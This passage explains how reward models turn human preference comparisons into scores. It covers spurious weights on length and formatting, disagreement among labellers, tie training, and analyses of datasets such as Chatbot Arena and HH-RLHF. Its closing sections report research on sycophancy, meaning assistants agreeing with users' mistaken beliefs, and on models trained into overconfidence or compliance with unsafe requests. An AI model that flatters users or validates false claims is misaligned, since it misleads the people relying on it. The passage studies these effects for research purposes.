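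One likely reason why results differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning is that the reward model scores different texts in each. In best-of-n, all the responses come from a fixed model. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the responses that the reward model has to score next, so an error that seldom matters among the first 16 responses can become common later. The variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's outputs may also affect the result, in addition to its accuracy, according to a finding that Malik and colleagues cite. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, rather than downloading the finished model.

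### Comparing scores

The yeast response in the bread example scored 1.4. Suppose the same reward model gives 3.2 to the response "Lima" when the prompt asks for the capital of Peru. This doesn't mean "Lima" is the better response, because training compares only responses to the same prompt and doesn't determine the general level of scores for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a geography prompt would fit the labels just as well.

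A higher average score on geography prompts than on baking prompts therefore doesn't show that a policy is better at geography. Comparing two policies on the same prompts avoids this problem, because each prompt shifts both policies' scores by the same amount.

Scores from two reward models are even harder to compare, since one may range from −2 to 2 and another from −30 to 10. Malik and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether reward models favour text from their own starting models. They collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, used each reward model's scores to rank the eight on each prompt, and compared the average ranks. The reward models slightly favoured their own starting model or its relatives. Ranks can be compared across reward models, but they discard the size of the differences between scores, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

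Scores from some other models are easier to compare across prompts. An outcome reward model learns from solutions that are each marked correct or incorrect on their own. Its output is meant to be the probability that a solution is correct, so a score of 0.9 should mean the same for two different problems if the probabilities are accurate.

### A literary paragraph with a low score

Suppose a novelist suspects that reward models have poor taste. She takes a paragraph from a published novel in which a widow clears out her husband's shed and finds his reading glasses in a paint tin. She enters "Write a paragraph about grief" as the prompt and the paragraph as the response, and a chat reward model gives it −2.1. (The scores are again invented.)

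For comparison, she asks a chatbot for a paragraph about grief, and it writes that grief is a journey with no map. The reward model scores this paragraph 1.3. The two scores differ by 3.4, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 97% chance that a labeller would choose the chatbot's paragraph.

She now knows that this reward model ranks the chatbot's paragraph above the novel's for this prompt. If a policy wrote both in training, the chatbot's version would get more reward. Several other conclusions are tempting, but she doesn't yet have the evidence for them:

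- That 97% of labellers would agree. The reward model's training pairs may contain nothing like a page from a novel, in which case the formula is extrapolating.
- That the style caused the low score. The paragraph never mentions grief and refers to people the prompt didn't introduce. A labeller looking for a helpful answer might mark it down for ignoring the request, however well it was written.
- That the reward model dislikes literary prose in general, or that other reward models would rank the two paragraphs the same way. She has tried one paragraph on one network.
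- That the reward model is bad at its job. It may be very good at ranking answers to everyday questions, and a high score on RewardBench 2 wouldn't tell her how it handles fiction.
- That the developer wanted this ranking. The developer may never have considered the case.

She could deal with the second problem by describing the scene in the prompt, so that both paragraphs answer the same request. Whether the result matters would still depend on the product. A help-desk assistant will probably never write about a widow's shed, but the reward model for a fiction-writing tool has to score paragraphs like this one.

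## How does training turn comparisons into scores?

To produce the scores, training uses the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse: it starts from the labellers' choices and looks for scores that fit them.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, starts from the original form of the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a positive strength $p$, and its chance of beating another response is its share of their combined strength:

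$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A network's output can be negative, so the next step is to write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives the familiar formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the bread example, the scores of 1.4 and −0.3 correspond to strengths of about 4.1 and 0.74, which give the same 85% chance as before.

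Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset of choices is a product of many such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. For one pair, with $y_c$ as the chosen response and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the loss is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

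The gap of 1.7 gives a loss of 0.17 if the labeller chose the yeast response and 1.87 if the labeller chose the flour response.

The gradient tells the algorithm which way to change the network's parameters, $\theta$, and how strongly:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \big(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_c - \nabla_\theta r_r\big)$$

Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. The strength of the push is the probability the model gave to the rejected response being the better one. It is 0.15 if the labeller chose the yeast response, 0.85 if the labeller chose the flour response, and 0.5 if the two scores were equal. Training therefore reacts most strongly to pairs where the model disagrees with the labeller, including those where the labeller clicked the wrong button.

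The same network scores every response, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of other responses. If the chosen response was longer and more accurate, the update can increase how much either feature raises the score. Lambert notes that developers usually train on each pair only once, to avoid fitting the pairs too closely.

### What the comparisons determine

Suppose many labellers compare the same two responses, A and B, and a share $p$ of them choose A. If A's score exceeds B's by $d$, the average loss is:

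$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this expression is $\sigma(d) - p$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means that the predicted chance equals the actual share:

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap between the two scores that minimises the loss is the log-odds of the labellers' choices. If 60% of labellers choose A, the gap is 0.41; 75% gives 1.10, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60. If every labeller chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops or the developer penalises large scores.

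So the gap in scores measures how much labellers agree, which can be very different from how much better one response is. If 90% of labellers choose a response for its slightly neater layout, it scores 2.20 higher than the other. The gap is only 0.41 if 60% catch a serious factual error and choose the response without it, while the rest choose the other response.

The loss also depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, which is why the scores for "Lima" and the yeast response couldn't be compared. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt. Comparing responses across prompts would put their scores on a common scale, although it's not obvious what a labeller would mean by preferring "Lima" to an explanation of bread dough.

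Real datasets rarely include comparisons of the same two responses by many labellers. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots. In Chatbot Arena, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for it.

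The network gets around this by using features that many responses share. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 extension of the Bradley–Terry model that calculates each score as a weighted sum of measured features. A sports analyst can use such a model to rate a new team from its funding before it has played. A reward model instead learns its own features. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a simple neural network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. In practice, the log-odds rule therefore applies to kinds of pairs, such as those that differ mainly in length.

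### Longer responses that win 60% of the time

If labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the best-fitting bonus for being longer is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

If the length bonus is the same everywhere, it also affects pairs in which one response is better. A response with an advantage of 1.0 from its quality would win 73% of the time at equal length. With the bonus, its predicted chance of winning is 80% if it is longer and 64% if it is shorter.

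Real labellers might ignore length whenever one response is clearly wrong. A standard reward model can't fully reproduce that behaviour, because it scores each response separately. It can learn to give length less weight in very good responses, but it can't adjust that weight according to how much worse the other response is.

### Better responses that are always longer

Now suppose that labellers choose the better response 80% of the time, and that in every training pair the better response is also the longer one. A simple scorer gives some weight to being better and some to being longer. The labels determine only the sum of the two weights, which should be $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. These three scorers fit the training pairs equally well:

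| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Predicted chance that the better response wins in training pairs | Predicted chance that a short, good response beats a long, bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 1.19 | 80% | 27% |

A developer who tests them on new pairs collected in the same way will find no difference. The network's starting point and the details of training determine which one the network learns.

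Real datasets usually contain some short, good responses, so quality and length overlap only partly. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the simple policies in the paper, the DPO loss has the same form as the loss of a reward model that adds up weighted features. The analysis also assumes small gaps between scores, which makes it possible to solve for the weights.

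With one feature for quality and one for length, both scaled so that their average squared difference within a pair is 1, their solution becomes:

$$w_{\text{length}} \approx \frac{2\,(m_{\text{length}} - \rho\, m_{\text{quality}})}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen response's average lead in a feature, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the quality and length differences are correlated. Suppose $m_{\text{quality}}$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.6. If the chosen responses lead in length by 0.12 on average, their better quality would explain exactly that lead, and length gets no weight. If they lead by 0.17, length gets a weight of about 0.16.

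Moya and colleagues conclude that a feature like length will get some weight except when the numbers happen to cancel out. One important case where they cancel is when labellers respond only to quality, in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the network can measure quality perfectly. Length then adds no information, so its weight is zero. A lasting weight on length therefore needs another explanation. Labellers may like longer responses, or the network may be unable to detect everything that makes a response good, which leaves length as a useful clue.

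More pairs of the same kind don't remove this weight. Moya and colleagues divide the error on new data into one part that shrinks as the training set grows and another that comes from the changed relationship between features. They also trained a small neural network on simulated preferences and tested it on pairs in which the irrelevant features pointed to the worse option. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as they added training data. The weight does no harm, however, as long as longer responses are still better.

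### Labellers who disagree

Suppose 60% of labellers gain 1 unit of benefit from heavy formatting, while 40% use screen readers that handle it badly and lose 3 units. The average benefit is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. If each labeller always chooses the version that suits them, the formatted version wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher. This happens even though the formatting does harm on average and every labeller reported their own preference correctly.

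The result depends on how labellers choose. If each labeller's own choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, those who gain 1 from formatting would choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 3 would choose it 5% of the time. Formatting would then win 45.8% of comparisons and get a score of about −0.17. The score would correctly be negative, but the penalty would still be much smaller than the average loss.

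In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's mood, their use of a screen reader, or the instructions they were following. They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count.

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. For a reward model, the equivalent is the average chance that a response beats another drawn at random from the available options. This amounts to majority rule when there are only two options, but it can contradict the majority when there are three or more.

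An example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in a proof can be put in terms of formatting. Three versions of an answer give labellers these benefits:

| Version | Benefit | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A, heavy formatting | 10 for 60% of labellers, 0 for the other 40% | 6.0 |
| B, light formatting | 3 for 90% of labellers, 1 for the other 10% | 2.8 |
| C, plain prose | 2 for everyone | 2.0 |

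The 10% who get only 1 from B are among those who get nothing from A. Version A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote and has the highest average benefit. But B beats C with 90% of the vote, which gives B the highest Borda count. With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model would rank B above A even though most labellers prefer A.

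An option that beats every other one head-to-head is a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda counts can fail to select it. The paper also reports that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write any number of responses and changes as developers collect more data. In the formatting example, adding more responses like C would increase B's lead over A, even if nobody's opinion of A or B changed.

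The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the options, and a scorer that can give each option any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a real reward model. The pairs come from particular language models, so a style's score depends partly on what it was compared with. The theorem allows labellers to be inconsistent, because random variation in their choices can count as more hidden context.

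Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training still ranks options by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting that condition, but a strong dislike that only screen-reader users have for one kind of layout doesn't meet it.

However they are processed, comparisons alone can't in general show whether a feature benefits labellers on average. Suppose half the labellers in one population gain 3 from a feature and half lose 1, for an average of +1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50, so their labels look identical. Finding the size of each person's gain or loss requires another kind of information.

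Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for these effects in real data. They trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, another on its harmlessness comparisons and a third on both, with nothing in the third model's data to show which question each worker had answered. On prompts designed to get harmful answers, the helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one 52.4% of the time, and the harmlessness model did so 3.7% of the time. The rate for the combined model was 25.1%, because its single score had to be a compromise between the two standards.

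### Does the Bradley–Terry assumption hold?

According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a fixed true value, which each labeller judges with some personal error before choosing the response that seems better. It also assumes that the difference between a labeller's two errors follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, and that this distribution is the same for every prompt and pair.

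The exact shape of the distribution makes little difference. Replacing it with a normal distribution gives Thurstone's older model, which differs from Bradley–Terry mainly on near-unanimous choices. Under Thurstone's model, a 99% share produces a score gap about 9 times as large as a 60% share does, compared with about 11 times under Bradley–Terry.

The assumption that errors are equally large everywhere is more doubtful. Labellers who can't check an answer choose more randomly between right and wrong explanations, so training produces a smaller score gap between the two on those prompts, while a tidy layout may raise the score as much as it does on other prompts.

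The model also requires log-odds to add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two log-odds of about 0.41 add up to about 0.81, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. Labellers' choices may not follow this rule. In the formatting example, A beat B 60% of the time and B beat C 90% of the time, but A beat C only 60% of the time.

Labellers' combined choices can go in a circle even when each labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. No set of scores can represent a circle, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores all three equally and predicts 50% for each pair.

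Most preference datasets can't reveal such circles, because finding one takes comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt, and each response usually appears in only one comparison. A low loss on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence that labellers' preferences fit on a single scale. To test whether they do, a developer would have to collect repeated labels for every pair within some groups of responses.

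Sun and colleagues argue that the exact probabilities often don't matter. A developer who only wants to select the best of several responses just needs scores that put them in the right order. They propose training an ordinary binary classifier instead, and compare the two approaches across more than 12,000 experimental setups. But hidden context can mislead a reward model into getting the order itself wrong. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, so a correct order isn't always enough for it.

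### Other training objectives

One alternative is to ask labellers to rate each response and train the network to predict the ratings. If training minimises squared error, the network's best prediction is the average rating. In the formatting example, if 60% of labellers rate the change in benefit as +1 and the 40% who dislike formatting rate it as −3, the score is −0.6, which is correct. Ratings also put responses to different prompts on one scale. But the average is sensitive to how people use that scale. If the 40% gave a rating of −10 instead, the score would drop to −3.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

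A developer can also keep comparisons but ask labellers how much better the chosen response is. The loss then includes a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

With a margin of 1, the yeast response's lead of 1.7 over the flour response counts as only 0.7, and the push on the scores rises from 0.15 to 0.33. But the size of the margins matters. In the formatting example, margins of 1 for people who like formatting and 3 for those who dislike it leave the bonus almost unchanged at about 0.40. Margins of 0 and 2, which also differ by 2, turn it into a penalty of about 0.27. There's no obvious reason to prefer one result to the other.

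Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in features that shouldn't matter, and choosing the winner of each pair at random. Because the winner is random, the average loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the better response was always longer in the original data, a scorer could fit that data by rewarding length instead of quality. Adding ties between long and short versions of the same answer removes this ambiguity, because only the scorer with no weight on length fits both the original pairs and the ties.

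The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size were correlated with the better hotel in the training data. Trained without ties, the model was right on 92% of hotel pairs like those in training, but on only 64% when that correlation was reversed. Trained with ties, it was still right on 92% of the familiar pairs, and its accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 87%.

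*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of ties needed. The method first trains a model without ties, then keeps the ties whose two responses that model scores most unequally, since a tie it already scores equally has nothing to correct. On another version of the hotel task, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed pairs, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random.

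Their other task is closer to a question of style. The safer of two responses was always the right choice, but the researchers inserted emojis so that the safer response usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy without emojis. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. In both tasks, the researchers knew in advance which features were irrelevant.

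Outside such experiments, someone has to decide that two responses are equally good. A reply under the LessWrong post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* points out that a developer may only know what looks good after careful inspection. A response defending the post agrees that training on ties can't take a model beyond that standard, but predicts that it will make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance.

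Randomly picking winners for ties can also weaken a preference that labellers expressed. If labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, adding an equal number of these ties lowers the longer response's share of wins to 55% and its score bonus from 0.41 to 0.20. That is an improvement only if the developer doesn't want to reward length.

Labellers can also declare ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with older extensions that give a tie its own probability alongside a win for either response. In translation and summarisation, adding labelled ties to the training data lowered performance with the Bradley–Terry model but not with these extensions.

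When labellers apply different standards, a developer can train a separate score for each standard and choose explicitly how to combine the scores. A help-desk developer, for example, could give accuracy a large weight and layout a small one. This requires labels that record which standard each labeller was using, and even then, a tidy layout may influence a labeller's judgement of accuracy.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method doesn't need that record. Their network predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and the range widens when labels conflict for reasons missing from the network's input. On Anthropic's data, they ranked responses by a very low point in this range instead of the average, which penalises responses that some labellers would strongly reject. One version preferred the harmful response 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model,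 and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also trains a model to predict a distribution over scores, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty term to the Bradley–Terry loss. A small auxiliary network is trained to predict, from the reward model's hidden states, how the two responses differ in some feature, such as length. The more accurate its predictions, the larger the penalty. This method can detect relationships that a simple correlation would miss, and Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for length, format and flattery.

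The developer must still specify the unwanted feature and decide how heavily to penalise it. If every better response in the data is also longer, the penalty can't separate quality from length, because any scorer that ranks the pairs correctly also ranks the longer response higher.

**Scores without a separate reward model.** DPO uses the same loss as a reward model but defines the score through the policy itself:

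$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. A response scores well if training has made it more likely. Researchers call this score the implicit reward, and anyone with access to both models can calculate it.

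All three style examples also apply to DPO. If labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best-fitting policy multiplies the odds of writing the longer one instead of the shorter one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If $\beta$ is 1, it multiplies them by only 1.5.

In 2025, researchers also proposed using policy discriminators as reward models. A policy discriminator learns to tell whether two responses come from the same policy, so it can be trained without labels for which response is better. The developer picks a target policy, and a response scores well if it resembles what that policy would write. If this kind of reward model favours long answers, the first thing to check is whether the target policy writes long answers.

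## What do the compared responses and their labels teach?

The Bradley–Terry loss fits whatever comparisons a developer supplies, so much of what a reward model prefers depends on how people put those comparisons together. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three factors:

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, \ell) = \Pr(x) \cdot \Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x) \cdot \Pr(\ell \mid y_A, y_B, x)$$

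Someone writes a prompt $x$, one or more language models usually write the responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, and a labeller supplies the label $\ell$. Changing the prompt, the responses or the label can change what the reward model learns, even if the network and the loss stay the same.

The second factor limits what we can learn from the labels. If every pair in a dataset has either two answers with headings or two without, the labellers' choices can't reveal whether they like headings. Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses of a pair, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response labellers chose. The reward model may still reward or penalise a feature that isn't measurable, but it must have picked that up from something other than the labels, such as the starting model.

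### Finding preferences without a list

Researchers used to pick a few features they suspected mattered, such as length or politeness, and test each one. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could also find features nobody had thought of. Their method has three steps.

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to reconstruct this difference from a few features. It uses about four of its 32 features per pair, which pushes each feature towards representing one recurring kind of difference. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.

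Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs. If its answers don't correlate with the feature's activity, the researchers discard the feature. Neither step uses the labels, so a developer can find out what a set of pairs can measure before paying anyone to label it.

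The last step is a regression that predicts the labeller's choice from one feature, $z$, and the difference in word count, $d$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma d)$$

Because word count has its own term, a large $\beta$ for headings can't simply reflect a preference for longer responses.

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their results therefore apply to advice, opinion and conversation.

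They used AUC to measure how much the features explain. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same comparisons averaged 0.766.

Results varied widely around the average. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of traits explains nearly everything the reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so the list leaves out most of what that reward model learned.

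Movva and colleagues had some independent evidence that the features are real. In one dataset, labellers had explained why they chose a response. A language model matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

### The same instructions, different responses

Two of the datasets show how much depends on who or what writes the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both told their labellers to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 language models, at a setting that makes their output more random. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses that reflected diverse values.

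In PRISM, the responses in a pair tend to differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For example, when asked about abortion, one model gives substantive information and another declines to answer. The Community Alignment responses nearly all engage, but they differ in what they recommend or emphasise, such as practical steps or a change of mindset, optimism or criticism, and luxury or a tight budget. A reward model trained on PRISM can learn how much labellers dislike evasive answers, but it can learn less about whether they prefer optimistic advice.

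Asking one model for varied responses doesn't remove style from the comparison. Movva and colleagues describe style in Community Alignment as relatively consistent, but one of the strongest preferences they found there was for bullet points over paragraphs. A feature can receive a large weight even if it differs in only a minority of pairs, as long as labellers react strongly when it does.

### What labellers chose

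The table lists some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found. The Reddit data consists of comments written by people, with upvotes as labels. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
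| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
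| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The change in win rate is how often a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus how often it wins when the rival has more. For formatting in Chatbot Arena, +19 therefore means that the more formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time and the other about 40.5%. By the log-odds rule, a reward model that fits those votes gives formatting a bonus of roughly 0.4. Refusals win about 34.5% of the time, so they get a penalty of roughly 0.6.

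Labellers in all the datasets liked direct, relevant answers and structured layouts. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed from one dataset to another. Informal language helps a response on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurts it in HH-RLHF and PRISM, where it has the largest effect of any feature compared across datasets. Flippant jokes also help on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena and hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms does well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

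In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about Chatbot Arena by a different method. They listed traits in advance and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which response in each pair showed more of each trait. They calculated a trait's strength by multiplying how far it agrees with the votes, beyond chance, by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on it. When the order of responses is random, strength comes to the share of pairs in which the winner has more of the trait minus the share in which the loser does.

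In 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, followed by factual correctness at 0.11 and confident statements at 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. The figure for factual correctness should be read with some caution, because Gemini judged correctness too and may itself mistake a detailed, confident answer for a correct one.

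Refusals also scored only −0.05 for strength, despite the drop of 31 points, because strength depends partly on how often a trait comes up. Refusal was active in 16% of the pairs that Movva and colleagues studied, and 16% of −0.31 is −0.05. The same calculation for formatting gives about 0.09, roughly half of what Findeis and colleagues found. They didn't hold length fixed, so part of their figure may reflect a preference for longer answers, which also tend to have more formatting.

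Findeis and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. Meta had released one publicly, while Chatbot Arena users voted on the other, an experimental version. On the same prompts, the Arena version was more verbose almost every time (strength 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and had a more enthusiastic tone (0.95). Arena voters reward the first two traits, but the comparison can't show whether Meta tuned the model for their votes.

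### Correlations that a reward model can learn

Movva and colleagues warn that they can't be sure any of these features caused the labellers' choices. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused those choices.

The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably arose because labellers were rejecting irrelevant passages. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response began with a case for putting sustainability first. Another wanted help building a website and was told to consider its environmental impact. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labellers described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. The irrelevant passages were presumably there because the developers had asked a model for responses with diverse values.

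A reward model could fit these labels by penalising irrelevant material or by penalising any mention of sustainability. If it learned the second rule, it would also mark down a good answer about insulating a house.

Something similar may have happened with uncertainty in HH-RLHF. Many of the uncertain responses are confused or evasive, and a labeller who wants help is right to reject them. But a reward model trained on those choices may learn to penalise all expressions of uncertainty, including a careful warning that the evidence is mixed. Movva and colleagues note that this would fit earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

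The researchers also tested what happens when a developer overrules the labellers. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically declined a toxic request and the other complied, and the voters nearly always chose the one that complied. They trained one reward model on the original votes and others after swapping the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs. Swapping the labels raised accuracy on the safety subset of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other subsets didn't change significantly.

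The 37% safety gain in the paper's abstract is this gain of 37 percentage points in a reward model's accuracy. The researchers didn't train a policy to see whether it became safer. Because that subset rewards refusals, a reward model that had come to favour even unnecessary ones would also do well on it. Still, the test shows that a fairly small number of labels can determine the direction of a reward model's preference.

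In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) analyzed Dolci, an open preference dataset, and also trained a policy to check whether it picked up what the data appeared to reward. They used an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and applied a sparse autoencoder to the model's own hidden states instead of using a separate embedding model. They grouped the autoencoder's features into broader concepts and compared chosen and rejected responses in two ways. First, they grouped pairs on similar subjects and looked for concepts that appeared more often in the chosen responses within each group. Second, they picked a type of prompt, such as physics questions, and looked at how the chosen responses to those prompts differed from the rejected ones.

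The researchers then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The first kind of prediction accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (an $R^2$ of 0.9). The second kind, about particular types of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected this to be lower than the first, because a given type of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. They sampled responses to prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions might be less accurate on other prompts.

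Formatting, stock refusal phrases and a typical assistant's tone stood out across the dataset. Some of the other patterns were probably unintended. Many pairs in Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on safety after DPO. It also became more likely to adopt the user's framing on speculative physics questions instead of correcting it, and it added more links on sensitive topics.

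A model can learn a trait that isn't common in its training data. In a separate experiment, the same researchers rewrote responses for 5% of the prompts used in instruction tuning and added new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts used in DPO. These changes were enough to teach the model traits such as overconfidence, cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins. Because they changed both stages, the result doesn't show what the preference pairs would have done alone.

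### Do labellers reward agreement?

The physics example is a case of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to go along with what the user believes or wants to hear. Sharma and colleagues drew attention to it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), where they found it in five assistants. Since then, a common explanation has been that human labellers reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested that explanation on three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

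The researchers first had to distinguish sycophancy from warranted agreement, because a user who is right should be told so. A language model acting as grader identified each claim a user made and classified it as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or unsupported. It then rated how far each response agreed, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. On 299 responses, the grader's judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. In every disagreement, the grader called the agreement inappropriate and the majority didn't, so it may slightly overstate how common sycophancy is.

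The researchers then compared the chosen and rejected responses:

| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won 28.4 of every 48.2 pairs in which the responses differed in agreeableness, or about 59%. That is almost the same as the win rate for formatted responses. If nothing else explained the 59%, a reward model would give the more agreeable response a bonus of nearly 0.4. For Community Alignment, the bonus would be only 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this signal weak, partly because ties are so common, but ties have little bearing on what a reward model learns when responses differ.

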